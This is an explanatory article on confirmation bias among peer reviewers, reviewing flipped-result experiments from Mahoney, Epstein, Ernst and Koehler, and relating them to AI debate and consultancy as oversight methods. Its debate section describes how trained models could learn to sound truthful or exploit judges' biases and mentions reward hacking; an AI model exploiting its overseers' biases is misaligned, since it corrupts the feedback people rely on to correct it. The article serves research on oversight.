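# Confirmation bias among scientists and expert reviewers who evaluate studies

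## How bias in judging studies is tested, and why it matters for AI debate

Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek, read or weigh evidence in ways that favour what one already believes. It is a practical concern in science because scientists judge one another's work to decide which studies to trust. Before a journal publishes a paper, the editor normally sends it to specialists, called referees, who assess it and recommend acceptance, changes or rejection. This practice, known as peer review, works as intended only if referees can tell good studies from bad ones regardless of their findings.

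Suppose two referees who hold the same opinion on a disputed question each review a version of a manuscript. The methods sections are identical, but the results support their opinion in the first referee's copy and contradict it in the second's. The first referee praises the design, and the second finds many flaws in it. With only two people, the difference might arise because one referee is harsher than the other. With a hundred referees randomly assigned to the two versions, differences in harshness average out, so if the groups still judge the methods differently, the results must have influenced their judgment.

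### Beliefs and wishes

A prior belief is what a person thinks about a question, and how strongly, before seeing a particular piece of evidence. A result is agreeable to that person if it fits the belief and contrary if it conflicts with it, so the same finding can be agreeable to one referee and contrary to another.

People often confuse confirmation bias with motivated reasoning, which is reasoning steered by the wish to reach a certain conclusion. A researcher who has built a career on a theory may want it to be true and so read favorable data leniently. But confirmation bias can occur even when people don't care what the answer is. *Confirmation Bias and Organized Skepticism*, a textbook chapter, illustrates this with a task that the psychologist Peter Wason devised in 1960. The player sees three numbers, say 2, 4, 8, and must find the rule behind them by proposing other triples and hearing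 whether they fit. Most people guess a rule such as doubling and then propose only triples that obey it, like 3, 6, 12, even though they have no stake in that rule being right. These triples all fit, because the actual rule is any three numbers in increasing order. Proposing 1, 2, 3 would have exposed the mistake, since it fits without doubling. An editor can exclude referees who have a financial or personal interest in the outcome, but the remaining referees can still have confirmation bias.

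Careful readers can show the bias too. Edwards and Smith (1996), in *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments*, found in two experiments that people spent longer on arguments that conflicted with their beliefs, worked harder to refute them and then judged them weaker. A reader who does this may well feel rigorous, but is applying that rigour unevenly.

### Students and the death penalty

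In *Biased assimilation and attitude polarization*, which set the pattern for later experiments, Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979) surveyed 151 Stanford undergraduates about capital punishment and picked 48 with firm, consistent views, half in favour and half opposed. Each student read about two invented studies, one finding that the death penalty deterred murder and the other finding the reverse. One study tracked murder rates over time, and the other compared states with and without the penalty. The researchers varied which design went with which result, so that neither result had the better method overall. Students first saw only the result, then read a description of the method and criticisms of it, and rated how well each study was conducted on a scale from −8 to 8. Both groups gave the higher rating to the study that agreed with them.

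Guess and Coppock (2020), in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, reprint those ratings beside their own, which came from 118 people who went through the same procedure online in 2014:

| Evaluators | Study finding deterrence | Study finding the reverse | Gap in favour of the agreeable study |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1979, in favour of the penalty | 1.5 | −1.6 | 3.1 |
| 1979, opposed | −2.1 | −0.3 | 1.8 |
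| 2014, in favour | 4.02 | 0.78 | 3.24 |
| 2014, opposed | −0.56 | 2.25 | 2.81 |

The last column shows the agreement effect, the difference in rated quality between studies whose results agree with the evaluator's prior belief and studies with the same methods whose results conflict with it. The effect was still present 35 years later, after a change from paper to computer screens.

Lord and colleagues' more famous claim from 1979, that mixed evidence polarises people, has held up less well. They based it on students' reports that, after reading both studies, supporters of the death penalty had become more supportive and opponents more opposed. Guess and Coppock point out that every student saw the same mixture, so the experiment had no control condition. When they randomly gave people different amounts of evidence for and against, people on both sides moved in the direction of the evidence.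 Kuhn and Lao (1996), in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, had already found that genuine polarisation occurs but is infrequent, and Benoît and Dubra (2016), in *A Theory of Rational Attitude Polarization*, argue that even unbiased readers could polarise. People can apparently give a contrary study a lower rating and still learn something from it. This is only limited reassurance about peer review, because the editor receives the reviewer's rating, whatever the reviewer learned from the study.

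### The logic of a flipped-result experiment

A referee judges whether the question is worth asking, whether the methods can answer it and whether the conclusions follow. The judgement of the conclusions depends on the results, but the judgement of the methods should not, because the results don't change the size of the sample or how well the control group was chosen. In 1942 the sociologist Robert Merton counted "organized scepticism" among the norms of science, meaning that the community accepts a claim only after peers have scrutinised it. On this view peer review exists partly to catch authors' biases, and it will do so poorly if referees share them. Results-blind review tries to prevent referees' biases from affecting their judgement by having them assess the question and methods before they know the results.

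A flipped-result experiment measures how much a study's results affect evaluators' judgment of the rest of the study. The experimenter prepares two versions of a study description, identical except that their results point in opposite directions, and randomly assigns each evaluator one version to read. The evaluators then rate the study's quality, as the psychologist Michael Mahoney had journal referees do in the 1970s. Random assignment gives the two groups roughly the same mix of knowledge, severity and opinion, so a gap in average ratings too large to be due to chance must come from the results.

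Ditto, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *At Least Bias Is Bipartisan*, trace this reasoning to invariance, a principle from rational choice theory which holds that a judgment should not change when only irrelevant features of the case change. They pooled 51 experiments of this general kind on American political topics, with more than 18,000 participants. The average correlation between how well the information suited a person's politics and how favourably the person rated it was 0.245, where 0 would mean no relation and 1 a perfect one. Liberals and conservatives hardly differed (0.235 and 0.255). The effect is modest and well established among Americans judging politically charged material.

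Evaluators may rate the two versions differently for reasons other than confirmation bias. If one version reports an effect and the other reports none, evaluators may prefer the one with an effect whatever they believe, which is called positive-outcome bias. To separate the two biases, an experimenter needs evaluators with opposing prior beliefs. Let *D*₁ be the average rating of version A minus that of version B among people who believe A's conclusion, and *D*₂ the same difference among people who believe B's. A general preference for A's kind of result raises *D*₁ and *D*₂ equally, while an agreement effect, a preference for conclusions one already believes, raises *D*₁ and lowers *D*₂. If the two effects add together, the average agreement effect is (*D*₁ − *D*₂)/2 and the general preference is (*D*₁ + *D*₂)/2. In the 1979 ratings, with the deterrence study as version A, *D*₁ is 3.1 and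 *D*₂ is −1.8, so the agreement effect is 2.45 points and the general preference for the deterrence study is 0.65 points. The calculation is impossible if all the evaluators share one belief or if nobody has asked them what they believe.

An evaluator with good grounds for a belief may reasonably treat a contrary result as a sign that something went wrong in the study, and this need not be bias. Ditto and colleagues concede that such explanations are very hard to rule out. They consider them less plausible when the two versions of a study differ only in the result, and when evaluators rate the study's quality rather than the truth of its conclusion.

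### AI debate and consultancy

Some proposals for supervising advanced AI require a person to act much like a referee, judging an argument that they could not have produced. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), written at the AI company OpenAI, sets out the best known of these proposals. In this zero-sum game, two AI systems each answer a question, then take turns making short statements, up to a limit. A judge, who may be a person or a weaker AI model, reads the exchange and picks the winner. The judge might be told to choose whichever system said the most useful true thing.

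Irving and colleagues give the example of choosing a holiday. One AI system proposes Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited service takes two weeks. The judge only needs to know enough to assess the point still in dispute, not everything about both places. Debate depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which Irving and colleagues treat as an open empirical question.

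They support it with an analogy from complexity theory, which classifies computational problems by the resources needed to solve them. In the analogy, the judge is a fast algorithm *H* that accepts or rejects. On a question *q*, the first debater makes a statement *x* and the second replies with *y*. The first debater can force a win exactly when some *x* exists such that *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*) accepts for every possible *y*. Each further round adds another "some" or "every". With enough rounds and perfect play, debate can settle any problem in PSPACE, a class that computer scientists believe includes far more than a fast algorithm could solve alone. However, the theorem lets the designer choose *H* to suit the problem. Nobody chooses a human judge's opinions that way, and the theorem doesn't establish what perfect debaters would say to a judge who already favors one side.

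Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, turned the idea into an experimental procedure, with both people and AI systems as debaters. The question concerns a short story that the debaters have read and the judge has not. The judge begins by giving a probability for each of two answers. The debaters write opening statements without seeing each other's, then everyone takes turns. Debaters can quote short passages from the story, which the judge knows are verbatim. The judge updates the probabilities every round and decides when to stop. The judge's score is the base-2 logarithm of the final probability on the correct answer, minus a small penalty for each extra round. Ignoring that penalty, a judge who ends at 80 per cent on the right answer scores about −0.3, one who stays at even odds scores −1, and one who ends at 20 per cent scores about −2.3.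 Because this rule penalises confident errors heavily, judges do best by reporting their uncertainty honestly. Each debater's score depends in the same way on the probability that the judge gives to that debater's answer.

Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI system argues for an assigned answer that is right half the time. The judge questions the system before deciding. Michael and colleagues doubled the consultant's text limit so that the judge would see as much argument per round as in a debate. They meant consultancy as a worst-case version of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common method in which people rate a model's outputs and training makes highly rated outputs more likely. If the raters cannot tell true answers from false ones, the model learns to sound truthful.

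Debate can also supply the ratings, as its designers intended. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026), for example, one copy of a model solves a mathematics problem, another copy criticises the solution, and a weaker model votes eight times on whether the solution is correct. If six votes go to the solver, the solver's basic reward is 0.75 and the critic's is 0.25, and training adjusts the model towards whatever earned more. Human judging would take a lot of time, so Irving and colleagues proposed training another model to predict human verdicts and letting it decide most debates. An accurate predictor will reproduce the judges' leanings as well as their good sense.

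### Why the judge's beliefs matter

A judge's random errors do limited harm because they mostly cancel out over thousands of verdicts, so the better argument still scores higher on average. Systematic errors go in the same direction each time, so repeating or averaging judgments does not remove them, and a system trained on the verdicts can learn to exploit them. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), lists judges' idiosyncratic priors and cognitive biases among the sources of systematic error.

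Irving and Askell (2019) gave an early statement of the problem in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*. They thought a judge who starts out biased could still reach sound verdicts if they yield once a debater points the bias out. But a judge with too much confirmation bias might accept misleading evidence and then refuse to hear why it was misleading, in which case the winning strategy could be to exploit the bias. Debate would then improve on judges above some threshold of ability and worsen the failings of those below it. Irving and Askell offered the threshold only as an intuition, and thought it might vary by question. They mainly asked for experiments with people in all the roles, since nobody knew which side of the threshold people fall on.

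The experiment by Michael and colleagues cannot settle this, because it used fictional stories on which judges' prior beliefs had almost no bearing. In 91 per cent of the debates, the judge's initial confidence was between 45 and 55 per cent. More recent experiments, including the one in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), recruit judges who already hold a view, which is closer to how debate would be used in practice. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) imagine an AI research agent, trained through debate, that works alone in a sealed data centre and sends back something like a research paper. Their argument for its safety assumes that human input rewards correct answers reliably enough, and they confine the agent to topics on which they expect people to have less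 systematic bias. People judging debates about such work would face the same kinds of questions as a referee, such as whether an experiment supports the conclusion drawn from it.

Specialist judges can check technical claims that a lay judge would have to take on trust. They also know how studies usually go wrong, and their training is supposed to have taught them to give a study's method more weight than its results. Irving and Askell hoped that researchers might find, train or assemble "superjudges", and suggested comparison with known expert judgment as one way to spot good candidates, though they cautioned that knowing a field may be quite different from judging a debate well. Specialists who have worked for years on a disputed question have also usually formed a view of the answer, unlike someone who reads a few quotations from an unfamiliar story and starts near even odds.

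## Experiments that gave referees the same manuscript with different results

The undergraduates who rated the death penalty studies in 1979 had little experience judging research. Two years earlier, *Publication Prejudices* (Mahoney, 1977) had reported a similar test on regular referees for a scientific journal. Mahoney doubted that a scientific career makes people better at facing contrary evidence. He and a colleague had compared the reasoning of 30 scientists with that of 15 Protestant ministers who had relatively little education, and the ministers used disconfirming logic almost twice as often.

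### A study of rewards in five versions

Mahoney chose a question that divided psychologists at the time. Behaviourists, who explain behaviour largely by its consequences, favoured rewarding children for classroom work. Critics argued that a child who works for prizes may come to value the work less and lose interest when the prizes stop. Almost all behaviourists replied that rewards often increase interest. Mahoney picked 75 people from the 1974 guest reviewer list of the *Journal of Applied Behavior Analysis*, which energetically promoted behaviourist methods, and presumed that they would welcome evidence in favour of rewards.

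The manuscript described an invented experiment on three groups of preschool children, who could play with wooden puzzles or look at books. After two weeks of ordinary play, one group spent four weeks earning toy prizes for solving more puzzles. Another group had the same puzzles and books but no prizes, and a control group had neither puzzles nor books. Six weeks after that, all the children could play freely without rewards for another four weeks. The dispute was about what children do once rewards have ended, so only this last period mattered for it.

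An associate editor of the journal confirmed that the introduction and methods were acceptable. Mahoney then wrote five versions with the same introduction, methods and bibliography, and randomly assigned 15 referees to each. The agreeable version contained data that favoured rewards. For the contrary version, he swapped the data of the rewarded children and the children who had played without prizes, so that the same curves now counted against rewards. A no-results version stopped after the methods. The last two versions had mixed results, in which one group scored higher but was losing interest. In the discussion section of one, he argued that rewards had done no harm, and in the other that they had undermined the children's interest.

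The referees thought they were reviewing a submission to a book on behaviour modification. Those who received incomplete manuscripts were told that the authors were still preparing the missing parts, which the editor would assess separately. Of the 57 referees who later answered a questionnaire about the deception, only four said they had been somewhat suspicious.

Referees rated each part of the manuscript as poor, marginal, adequate or good, which Mahoney scored as 0, 2, 4 and 6. He scored their recommendations the same way, from 0 for rejection, through 2 for acceptance with major revisions and 4 for acceptance with minor ones, to 6 for outright acceptance. He received 67 reviews:

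| | Agreeable results | Contrary results | No results | Mixed results, favourable discussion | Mixed results, unfavourable discussion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews received | 12 | 14 | 14 | 13 | 14 |
| Relevance of topic | 5.2 | 4.9 | 5.1 | 5.2 | 5.3 |
| Methods | 4.2 | 2.4 | 3.4 | 2.5 | 2.7 |
| Presentation of data | 4.3 | 2.6 | – | 1.3 | 2.0 |
| Scientific contribution | 4.3 | 2.4 | 4.5 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
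| Recommendation | 3.2 | 1.8 | 3.4 | 0.5 | 1.4 |
| Pointed out a misprint | 25% | 71.4% | 35.7% | 53.8% | 28.6% |

Referees considered the methods slightly better than adequate in the agreeable version but closer to marginal in the contrary version, though the methods were the same. Their average recommendation was between major and minor revisions for the agreeable version and slightly worse than major revisions for the contrary one. One referee called the agreeable version "a very fine study" and doubted that the unseen discussion could be far wrong. A referee of the contrary version wrote "There are so many problems with this paper" and could not imagine a discussion that would save it.

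The no-results version gives some idea of whether agreeable results raised the ratings or contrary ones lowered them. Referees rated its methods 3.4 on average, about midway between the other two versions, which suggests a little of both effects. Their average recommendation for it, also 3.4, was at least as good as for the agreeable version, so only the contrary results seem to have affected recommendations. But referees who cannot see the results may give the authors the benefit of the doubt. One recommended publication provided that the rest was as well written as the part supplied. Mahoney nevertheless thought results-blind review might be a remedy.

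Because of an accidental misprint, the methods section said that the researchers had divided eight children into groups of three, which is impossible, and the results table showed data for 12. Three of the 12 referees whose version agreed with their views pointed out the problem, compared with ten of the 14 whose version contradicted them. We would expect this from Edwards and Smith's finding that people work harder to refute arguments they disagree with. A stricter standard for methods could explain a low rating but not this difference, because the numbers were equally wrong in both versions. Some referees who liked the paper may, however, have seen the error and thought it too trivial to mention.

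### How firm the result is

The comparison between agreeable and contrary results involved only 26 people. Methods ratings did not differ significantly among the five groups overall (*F* = 1.35, *p* about 0.26), but the difference between the agreeable and contrary versions was barely significant (*t* = 2.06, *p* about 0.04). Mahoney had planned that comparison in advance, so he was entitled to test it whatever the overall result.

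The confidence intervals in the paper make the result look more secure than it is. Mahoney gives an interval from 0.34 to 3.78 for the gap in methods ratings, which is centred on the *t* statistic, 2.06, instead of the gap itself, 1.8. The other intervals in his table contain the same mistake. Centred correctly, the interval runs from about 0.1 to 3.5 points for methods and from about 0.1 to 2.7 for the recommendation. The true effect could therefore be almost nothing or nearly two categories on the rating form. With groups this small, only a methods gap of about 1.7 points or more could reach significance, so any significant gap was bound to look large.

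Among referees who read the agreeable or contrary version, methods ratings and recommendations had a correlation of 0.94, so they were almost the same measurement and do not independently confirm each other. Mahoney suspected a halo effect, in which referees form one general impression and score every part of the manuscript to match.

The misprint is a separate kind of evidence, but it's also fragile. The difference between three out of 12 and ten out of 14 has a two-sided *p* of about 0.047 on Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts. If one more referee of the agreeable version had mentioned the error, *p* would have been about 0.11.

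Mahoney inferred the referees' beliefs from the journal they reviewed for, so some of them may not have held the expected view. A larger sample would not have solved this problem. One referee who received the version without results wrote that the only results worth publishing would be a decline among the rewarded children, a finding that a loyal behaviourist should have disliked. If a few referees shared this view, the experiment probably understates the agreement effect among real believers.

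A more serious gap is that no critics of behaviourism took part. Mahoney measured *D*₁, the preference for the agreeable version among people presumed to believe its conclusion, but not *D*₂, the corresponding preference among people who believed the opposite. His 1.8 points could therefore combine an agreement effect with some general preference for the pro-reward version. Both versions reported clear differences between the groups of children, so positive-outcome bias is not an obvious reason for such a preference. But swapping the labels could have made the pattern of results less believable to psychologists of any school, and Mahoney would have needed referees who were critical of behaviourism to rule that out.

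The results from the mixed-results groups fit poorly with a simple account of confirmation bias. If referees favour whatever supports their views, they should have preferred the discussion that defended rewards. They gave it an average recommendation of 0.5, against 1.4 for the discussion that criticised rewards, though the difference is well within chance. Seven of the 13 readers of the favourable discussion reported the misprint, compared with four of the 14 readers of the critical one, which is the reverse of the pattern in the main comparison. That difference could easily be chance as well (*p* about 0.25), but anyone who emphasises the ten-against-three result from the main comparison should at least mention this one.

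Referees may have ignored the discussion because they already had enough to object to in the data. Several complained that the results were too ambiguous to support any conclusion, and the comments on both mixed versions were mostly hostile. Mahoney had also swapped the labels on the curves for about half the referees in each mixed group, so the favourable discussion did not always accompany the more favourable-looking data. The mixed groups suggest that these referees disliked unclear results and paid little attention to the author's interpretation, but they don't show that referees punish an author for an unwelcome conclusion.

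### Agreement between referees

After the referees submitted their reviews, Mahoney asked them how closely they expected to agree with one another, on a scale from 0 (no more agreement than chance) to 1 (perfect agreement). They predicted 0.72 for the recommendation, but he calculated 0.30. For the methods, they predicted 0.69 and he calculated 0.03. He found the contrast striking, and it does seem to reflect very badly on peer review.

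However, Mahoney's figures are not a fair test of whether referees agree. They are intraclass correlations, which measure how much of the variation in ratings comes from differences between manuscripts rather than between referees of the same manuscript. The formula (*F* − 1)/(*F* + *k* − 1) reproduces his values from his overall tests, where *k* is the number of referees per version, about 13. *F* = 6.69 gives 0.30 for the recommendation, *F* = 1.35 gives 0.03 for methods, and *F* = 0.14 gives −0.07 for relevance. The "manuscripts" in this calculation are the five versions, which all had the same topic and methods section. Referees had no real differences in methods to agree about, so completely fair referees would also have scored close to zero for methods, and a higher figure would have been a sign of more bias.

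The spread of ratings within each group is better evidence. Among referees who read the same contrary version, the methods ratings had a standard deviation of 2.4 points. Referees choosing among the four categories at random would have produced about 2.2. Ratings of the agreeable version varied less, with a standard deviation of 1.9, but it would still be hard to guess one referee's opinion from another's.

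The referees disagreed widely, so editors have good reason to consult more than one. Training might make referees agree more often, but Mahoney pointed out that a panel can agree perfectly because its members have the same prejudices.

### Liberal and less liberal referees

*Publish or Politic* (Abramowitz, Gomes and Abramowitz, 1975) reported a controlled experiment on journal review before Mahoney did, though he thought his was the first. It also included referees with opposing views, which his lacked. The experimenters sent referees a brief report comparing the psychological well-being of student political activists and non-activists. Its two versions were identical except that activists and non-activists were swapped throughout the results and discussion, so the group that looked healthier in one version looked less healthy in the other. The referees included specialists and non-specialists,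 and the experimenters had classed each of them as more or less politically liberal.

When a study includes referees on both sides of an issue, researchers can separate a preference for results that referees agree with from a general preference for one version of the manuscript. Abramowitz and colleagues found that some of the verdicts on whether the report deserved publication depended on the referee's politics. The researchers suggest that the bias depends on ego involvement, meaning how much the subject matters to a referee's sense of identity.

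When the same referees rated the report against specific criteria of scientific quality, their politics made little difference. In the rewards experiment, by contrast, the gap in methods ratings was larger than the gap in recommendations. The rating forms may explain part of this difference. Abramowitz and colleagues told their referees that they were trying out a form with fixed questions, and a referee who has to answer a series of narrow questions has less room to let a general impression decide every rating. But knowing that their reviews would not affect a real publication may also have made the referees more careful, or less engaged, than usual.

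The referees' political leanings were also an imperfect guide to the relevant belief. A liberal psychologist may sympathise with student activists but have no opinion about their mental health. And in a liberal profession, the less liberal half of the referees may include few conservatives. Both problems would tend to hide an agreement effect, so the lack of a clear difference on the specific criteria is only weak evidence against one.

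### Social work journals and an asthmatic child

William Epstein, an American consultant on social policy, submitted a fake article to journals whose editors believed they were making real decisions. Serebnick (1991), in *Identifying Unethical Practices in Journal Publishing*, reports that he sent it to 146 journals in social work and related fields. In half the copies, a social worker's intervention helped a child with asthma, and in the other half it did not. NCCPR, a group that campaigns against the removal of children from their families, adds in a blog post, *The naked emperors of social work* (2009), that the intervention was taking the child away from its parents. According to the post, 53 per cent of the journals that received the favourable version accepted it, compared with 14 per cent for the unfavourable one.

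When Epstein published the experiment in 1990, he called the numerical results tentative. He had divided the 146 journals into two groups within social work and two comparison groups outside it, and the percentages probably come from far fewer than 146 decisions. If they described all 146 journals, chance would be a very unlikely explanation. Epstein put more weight on the referees' comments. He thought few reviews from social work journals were knowledgeable, scientifically astute or objective, and that the best came from journals outside the field or with roots in other disciplines.

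It's also unclear which preference the acceptance rates reflect. Serebnick describes the suspected bias as a wish to see the value of social work confirmed. NCCPR takes the same figures as proof of a bias towards taking children from their parents, a practice it campaigns against. A social worker could easily have one of these leanings without the other, and the experiment can't distinguish between them. Positive-outcome bias would also produce the same gap, because the unfavourable version reported that the treatment had no effect. Epstein, like Mahoney, inferred his referees' beliefs from their field.

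Epstein (2004) later repeated the experiment with two fake articles instead of one. Each had a favourable and an unfavourable version, which he sent to two randomised groups of 31 social work journals. The difference in acceptance rates was significant for one article but not for the other, though the results were significant overall when combined with those of the earlier experiment. He also had four assessors compare the referees' reports with a high-quality review from a prestigious journal of clinical psychology, and they judged 73.5 per cent of the reports inadequate. Because the two articles gave different results, the findings of the other experiments in this group, each of which used a single manuscript, may reflect the particular paper rather than a general tendency among referees.

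After the first experiment, a group of journal editors led by John Schuerman, who edited *Social Service Review*, complained about Epstein to the National Association of Social Workers, whose code of ethics prohibits deceit and requires researchers to obtain informed consent. In remarks to the *New York Times* quoted by NCCPR, Schuerman objected to the time the hoax had taken up for busy reviewers and staff, and to the "chagrin and embarrassment" of editors who had accepted the article. He also said that his own journal had not been fooled, because an editor had noticed that part of the text was copied from an earlier article. A rejection for plagiarism is not evidence of a journal's attitude to social work, so such rejections would blur any comparison between the two versions.

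In December 1988 a review board ruled that Epstein had violated the code on both counts. He appealed, and the association's executive committee decided that the case was a disagreement about research methods and cleared him. Serebnick recounts that his defenders argued that editors who knew about the experiment would have behaved differently, and that informed consent exists to protect people more vulnerable than journal editors. The case also prompted Mahoney to reveal that three editors had tried to have him fired or denied tenure after his own experiment. Of the 57 referees who answered his questionnaire, however, only 13 reacted negatively, and all of them asked to see the results.

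### An unconventional treatment for obesity

In an experiment published in 2000, Karl Resch, Edzard Ernst and John Garrow gave each referee one of two versions of a paper, which differed in the treatment tested but not in the result. Geoff Watts, writing in *Times Higher Education*, describes the manuscript as a short, methodologically sound and fictitious trial of an appetite suppressant against a placebo. In one version the suppressant was hydroxycitrate, which the experimenters regarded as an orthodox drug, and in the other it was homeopathic sulphur. Ernst reports in *Are reviewers biased against unconventional therapies?* that the 398 reviewers, far more than in the rewards experiment, were recruited through searches of the medical database Medline and randomly assigned to one version.

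Garrow edited the *European Journal of Clinical Nutrition*, so the team could send out the paper on the journal's stationery. They invented a research institute in Vienna, where many real institutes have similar names, and made up authors by changing the initials of real researchers. One regular reviewer became suspicious after learning that colleagues had slightly different copies. Watts reports that no one else noticed the deception.

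Reviewers rated the homeopathic version significantly lower for importance, on a scale from trivial to a major contribution. They also scored the paper on eight other aspects, including its methods, discussion and reliability, and the two versions did not differ significantly on any of them. Watts interprets this as gut dislike, because the reviewers marked the paper down even though they could find nothing specific to criticise. Garrow was surprised that the difference in importance was so small. He concluded that an orthodox journal would be quite likely to accept a well-conducted trial of an unconventional remedy, and that journals publish few such trials because researchers carry out few.

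The lower rating need not reflect prejudice. In *Biased Reviewers?*, a letter replying to Ernst, Green objected that the experiment took no account of whether there was any scientific reason to expect the unconventional treatment to work against obesity. The objection has some force when reviewers are rating importance. A reviewer who thinks that homeopathic sulphur cannot suppress appetite will expect nothing useful to follow from the finding, and may rate it as unimportant while accepting that the trial was well designed. The scores more or less fit this pattern. The experimenters did not separately recruit reviewers who believed in homeopathy, so they could not check whether believers would have rated the two versions the other way round.

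The experiment also drew criticism for deceiving reviewers, though it was milder than the criticism of Epstein. Robin Fox, who edited the journal that published the experiment, warned in an accompanying editorial that editors and reviewers depend on trust. Ernst called this a fair comment. Garrow asked how anyone could learn reliably about peer review without some benign deception.

### Overall verdicts and specific ratings

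In both the activist and the obesity experiments, referees' overall judgements shifted while their ratings of specific qualities stayed roughly the same. A study's importance can legitimately depend on its result, and so perhaps can the decision to publish it, but the rating of its methods should not. Mahoney's is the only one of these experiments in which the result changed the methods ratings. The clearest evidence here that agreeable results improve experts' opinion of identical methods therefore comes from 26 people who reviewed one manuscript for one community of psychologists in the 1970s.

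The distinction may not reassure an editor, since the overall recommendation most directly affects a paper's fate. On that measure, every experiment found that referees or journals were harder on the version they presumably found less welcome, although sometimes only for certain referees or for one of two articles. Four research teams working in different fields are unlikely to have got this pattern by chance. But journals may have been more willing to publish experiments that found bias, and nobody knows how many experiments that found none went unreported.

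Few researchers have added to this evidence since. In 1991 Serebnick called experiments like Epstein's rare. Kevin Boudreau, in a review of randomised experiments on working peer-review systems, revised in January 2026, still calls causal research on the subject limited. The reception that Mahoney and Epstein met may have discouraged others from trying. In all four experiments, referees' beliefs were also largely guessed from a journal, a profession or a political label. In his 1993 experiments, Jonathan Koehler asked scientists directly what they believed.

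## Experiments that measured scientists' beliefs first

Reviewing for a behaviourist journal is only a rough sign that someone believes in rewarding children for schoolwork. Experimenters can get closer to individual beliefs by asking evaluators what they think before showing them a study, recruiting them from organisations on opposite sides of a dispute, or inducing a belief as part of the experiment. Koehler induced beliefs in one of his experiments and recruited from opposed organisations in the other.

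### What knowing the belief adds

Experimenters who guess evaluators' beliefs instead of measuring them tend to underestimate the agreement effect. Suppose evaluators rate a study that agrees with their beliefs *a* points above one that contradicts them, but a fraction *m* of the evaluators believe the opposite of what the experimenter assumes. Their ratings lean the other way, so the average gap across the group is (1 − *m*)*a* − *ma*, or (1 − 2*m*)*a*. If the experimenter is wrong about one person in five, a true gap of 2 points appears as 1.2.

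Measuring how strongly people hold a belief also helps researchers check whether it causes the gap in ratings. If it does, people with stronger beliefs should show a larger gap. A general preference for one version of the study would not produce that pattern.

If experimenters asked evaluators about their beliefs after showing them a result, some would report a belief that matched it because of hindsight bias, the tendency to think one expected a result all along. Masnick and Zimmerman, in *Evaluating Scientific Research in the Context of Prior Belief*, therefore had 94 people make a prediction before reading a research report. People whose prediction matched the result rated the study's methodology higher than people whose prediction did not, and they also found the result more obvious, important and interesting. However, asking first may lead people to guess what the experiment is about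 or feel that they ought to be consistent.

Some experiments vary whether a study's results agree with its hypothesis, rather than with the reader's beliefs. In *Publication Bias in Academic Decision-Making in Clinical Psychology*, 303 researchers judged 16 invented abstracts, which differed in whether the results were statistically significant and whether they were consistent with the hypothesis. A result can confirm the hypothesis in an abstract and still contradict what the reader thinks.

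### Beliefs supplied in the laboratory

Koehler reported two experiments in *The Influence of Prior Beliefs on Scientific Judgments of Evidence Quality* (1993). In the first, he gave 297 advanced graduate students in the sciences beliefs of different strengths, then had them judge research reports that agreed or conflicted with those beliefs. The students rated reports that agreed with their beliefs higher, and the difference was larger among those with stronger beliefs.

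We would expect this gradient if the belief itself causes the effect. Because Koehler supplied the beliefs, the effect is also harder to attribute to the kind of person who becomes a behaviourist or a liberal. The students probably had little reason to want a belief to be true when they had acquired it for an experiment, so the result looks like confirmation bias with little motivated reasoning involved. It is less certain whether the same effect occurs with a belief that a scientist has built up over 20 years. Such a belief is usually stronger, which should enlarge the effect, but it also rests on knowledge of how studies in the field go wrong.

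In both experiments, the agreement effect was larger for general judgments, such as a study's relevance or overall methodological quality, than for specific ones, such as whether the randomisation was adequate. The activist experiment showed a similar difference, and the single mark for the whole methods section in Mahoney's study was also a general judgment.

### Parapsychologists and sceptics

In his second experiment, Koehler studied working scientists who disagreed about extrasensory perception (ESP), the supposed ability to receive information without the known senses. They judged an invented ganzfeld experiment, a standard test in parapsychology. In this test, a "sender" concentrates on a target picture or film clip while a "receiver" in mild sensory isolation describes whatever comes to mind. The target is usually one of four possibilities, so guessing is right about a quarter of the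 time. A higher score might indicate ESP, but it might also mean that the receiver could hear something from the sender's room or that the order of targets was predictable.

Koehler used these weaknesses to create a good and a bad version of the method. According to a detailed summary in the blog post *Koehler's influence on my prior beliefs* (2013), the versions differed in how the experimenters randomised the targets, how they separated sender and receiver, and whether the people judging the matches knew the right answer. Koehler paired each version with a positive result and with a negative one, making four reports. Some of the parapsychologists instead received the good or bad method without results.

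He took names from the mailing lists of parapsychological and sceptical organisations and sent one report to each of 195 parapsychologists and 131 sceptics. The reply rates were 38 and 30 per cent, or about 74 parapsychologists and 39 sceptics. They answered nine questions on seven-point scales and then wrote comments.

Both camps rated a study higher when its result agreed with their beliefs. This effect was larger among the sceptics, but the difference between the camps (*p* < 0.10) did not reach the usual threshold for significance. The sceptics had four versions of the report and the parapsychologists had six, so each version can have had only about ten or a dozen readers from each camp. The evidence that the effect exists is much stronger than the evidence that it was larger among sceptics.

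Even if sceptics' ratings do show the larger gap, sceptics need not be more biased. Suppose both groups favour reports that agree with their beliefs to the same degree, but both also find a failed ESP experiment slightly more credible than a successful one. That shared preference would widen the sceptics' gap and narrow the parapsychologists' gap. The sceptics may also have held their belief more firmly, and Koehler's first experiment showed that firmer beliefs produce larger gaps.

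Low reply rates could also have biased the results, because people could read the report before deciding whether to answer. The measured effect would be too small if the scientists most annoyed by a contrary report threw it away, and too large if annoyance made them more likely to reply. Similar reply rates in the two camps don't rule this out, because rates could still have differed between reports that supported a scientist's view and reports that contradicted it.

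### How a contrary result changes the reading

Koehler concluded that scientists tend to assume a study was properly conducted when they agree with its result, and become sceptical only when they disagree. An evaluator who reads this way will look less hard for faults in the agreeable study, without necessarily inventing faults in the contrary one. According to Kaplan's summary of the first experiment in *Effect of Belief Bias on the Development of Undergraduate Students' Reasoning* (2009), Koehler did not find that the gap came from harsh critiques of contrary reports.

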